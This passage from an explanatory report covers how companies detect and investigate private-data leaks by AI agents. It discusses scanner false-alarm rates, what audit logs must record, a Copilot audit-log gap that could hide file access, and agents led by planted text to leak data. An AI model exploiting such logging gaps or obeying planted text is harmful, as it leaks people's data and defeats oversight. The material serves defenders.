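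Other agents have less protection. Microsoft's *Map Purview capabilities to agent types* lists data classification as the only information protection for agents in Security Copilot and Fabric, Microsoft's data platform. Data classification can identify sensitive content but doesn't block it.

According to *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (Hoitingh, 2026), Microsoft extended Purview's DLP to Copilot Cowork in November. Microsoft has also announced DLP for agents that run on employees' computers, as many coding agents do. But *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (Hoitingh, 2026) explains that most of the features announced that month won't enter public preview until January 2027. Purview also won't scan files that users upload or link to in Copilot prompts until another preview arrives.

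### Why most alerts would be false

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if leaks are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 writes a day, and one write in 100,000 leaks private data. The scanner detects 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless writes. These numbers are invented for illustration. Over 100 days, the company would see the following:

| | Writes | Alerts |
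|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless writes | 999,990 | About 10,000 |

About one alert in 1,100 is a real leak. Staff would have to examine about 100 alerts a day and would find a leak roughly every 11 days. If the scanner blocked flagged writes instead of raising alerts, it would stop about 100 harmless ones a day.

In general, if r is the share of writes that leak, d the share of leaks detected and f the share of harmless writes flagged, the share of alerts that are real is

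dr / (dr + f(1 − r)).

Cutting false alarms helps more here than catching more leaks. Even a scanner that caught every leak would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each one. If a second check removed 76% of the false alarms, as GitHub's did with credentials, and kept all the real alerts, about one alert in 270 would be real.

The company could also scan only the writes that outsiders can read. If there are 500 of these a day and they include all the leaks, the scanner would raise about five alerts a day, and one in every 57 alerts would be real. The company would again have to find out who can read each destination, and the scanner would miss leaks between colleagues, such as Ruth's price plans reaching Daniel.

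Factory, which makes a coding agent, uses two separate models to catch its pattern scanner's errors. One looks for secrets the scanner missed, which produces some extra warnings. The other checks what the scanner flagged for false alarms.

Alerts can create a lot of work. GitHub's security team had more than 20,000 alerts about credentials stored in the company's own code, across 15,000 repositories, and took nine months to clear them (GitHub). About 90% concerned inactive test data, which left roughly 2,000 that needed work, Recachinas wrote in July 2026. Stored credentials are, however, far more common than the leaks in the example.

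### What a log must record

Suppose Ruth's company finds its price plans in a public comment. To work out how they got there, an investigator needs:

- the text that prompted the agent's actions, exactly as the agent read it
- the private data that the agent read
- the exact text that the agent wrote
- who could read the destination at that moment
- whether the agent or a user acted.

A link to the original issue is not enough, because someone may edit it later, as happened in the Pacman demonstration, or delete it.

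The log also has to record the repository's visibility at the time of the write. If the company has made the repository private since the leak, its current settings can mislead an investigator into thinking that only employees could ever have read the comment.

It is also hard to tell the agent's actions from the user's when both use the same account. If the agent posts a comment with Ruth's token, GitHub shows it under her name. Ruth might then have to prove that she didn't post the price plans herself.

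The table compares what an investigator can learn from a comment on GitHub, from Microsoft's records of its AI products, and from the history of a page in Notion. Larger customers may also have audit logs from GitHub and Notion.

| Evidence | GitHub comment | Microsoft's records | Notion page history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering text | The issue, if nobody has changed it | The user's prompt and references to the files accessed | Only text planted in that page |
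| Private data read | Not shown | References to Microsoft 365 files, with their labels | Not shown |
| Text written | Shown until someone deletes it | The agent's response | Versions saved at intervals |
| Readers at the time | Not shown | Not among the details Microsoft lists | Not shown |
| Agent or user | The account, which they may share | Separate records for Copilot, and separate identities for some agents | The account, which they may share |

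Microsoft's records are the most detailed of the three, but they are spread across several places. The audit log shows when an interaction happened, which service was involved and which files the agent accessed. Microsoft stores the text of prompts and responses in the user's mailbox, where investigators with the right permissions can search it. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* points out that if this text were kept in a general log, an attacker who took over an administrator's account could read it all there. A company therefore has to restrict who can open a complete record of what its agents read and write.

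Notion's saved versions may miss a short-lived leak, because an agent could add private text and remove it between two saves. Someone with the page open could still have read it.

Microsoft is also giving agents identities separate from people's. In December, it plans to finish extending these to agents from other companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Salesforce. A separate identity helps distinguish an agent's writes from a person's in the log, but only if the agent uses it for the write. If a coding agent on Ruth's laptop posts through her existing GitHub login, the post is logged under her account.

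A company may also fail to collect the records a service produces. SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) warns that Copilot's audit activity silently disappears from a company's collected logs if nobody has subscribed to the right feed. The security team may then take the lack of records to mean nothing happened.

### Missing entries in Copilot's audit log

In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio discovered that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file without recording the access in the audit log. He noticed the gap while testing a product that relied on the log, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. The gap could therefore arise by accident, and an employee could also use it to hide what they had read.

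Korman reported the flaw on 4 July. Microsoft classified it as "important" and told him a full fix would arrive on 17 August. It didn't assign a CVE number and said on a call that it had no plans to tell customers. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, had reported the same problem about a year earlier.

Microsoft's classification and fix support Korman's account. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an independent test after the fix, in which the audit log listed the files Copilot had used. The test covered only one prompt, so it doesn't rule out other gaps.

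Logs from before the fix may still be incomplete. If a company is investigating a leak from that period, a missing entry doesn't prove that Copilot never opened the file.

### Cleaning up after a leak

Someone should first stop the agent, or it may read the planted text again and repeat the leak. They should then save restricted copies of the planted text, the artifact and the logs before deleting the artifact or restricting access to it. Someone should disable any leaked key at once, without waiting for the investigation.

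After deleting a key from a comment, the company still has to rotate it (disable it and issue a replacement) and check whether anyone has used it. Some providers disable a key automatically when GitHub reports that it has leaked. Pogorelec reports that when people do it by hand, they take about 40 days on average, and about one exposed secret in five stays active for more than 90 days.

The company also has to look for copies in public forks, notification emails, connected chat channels and wiki page histories. It may need to ask fork owners to remove the data. It can delete notification emails from its own mail system, but not from a stranger's inbox.

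Private information in ordinary prose is harder to deal with than a leaked key, because it can't be disabled. If the price plans leak, Ruth's company can announce the new prices early or change them. If an employee's salary leaks, the company can't undo the leak, but it can delete the copies it finds and tell the employee what leaked and whether anyone outside the company could have read it.
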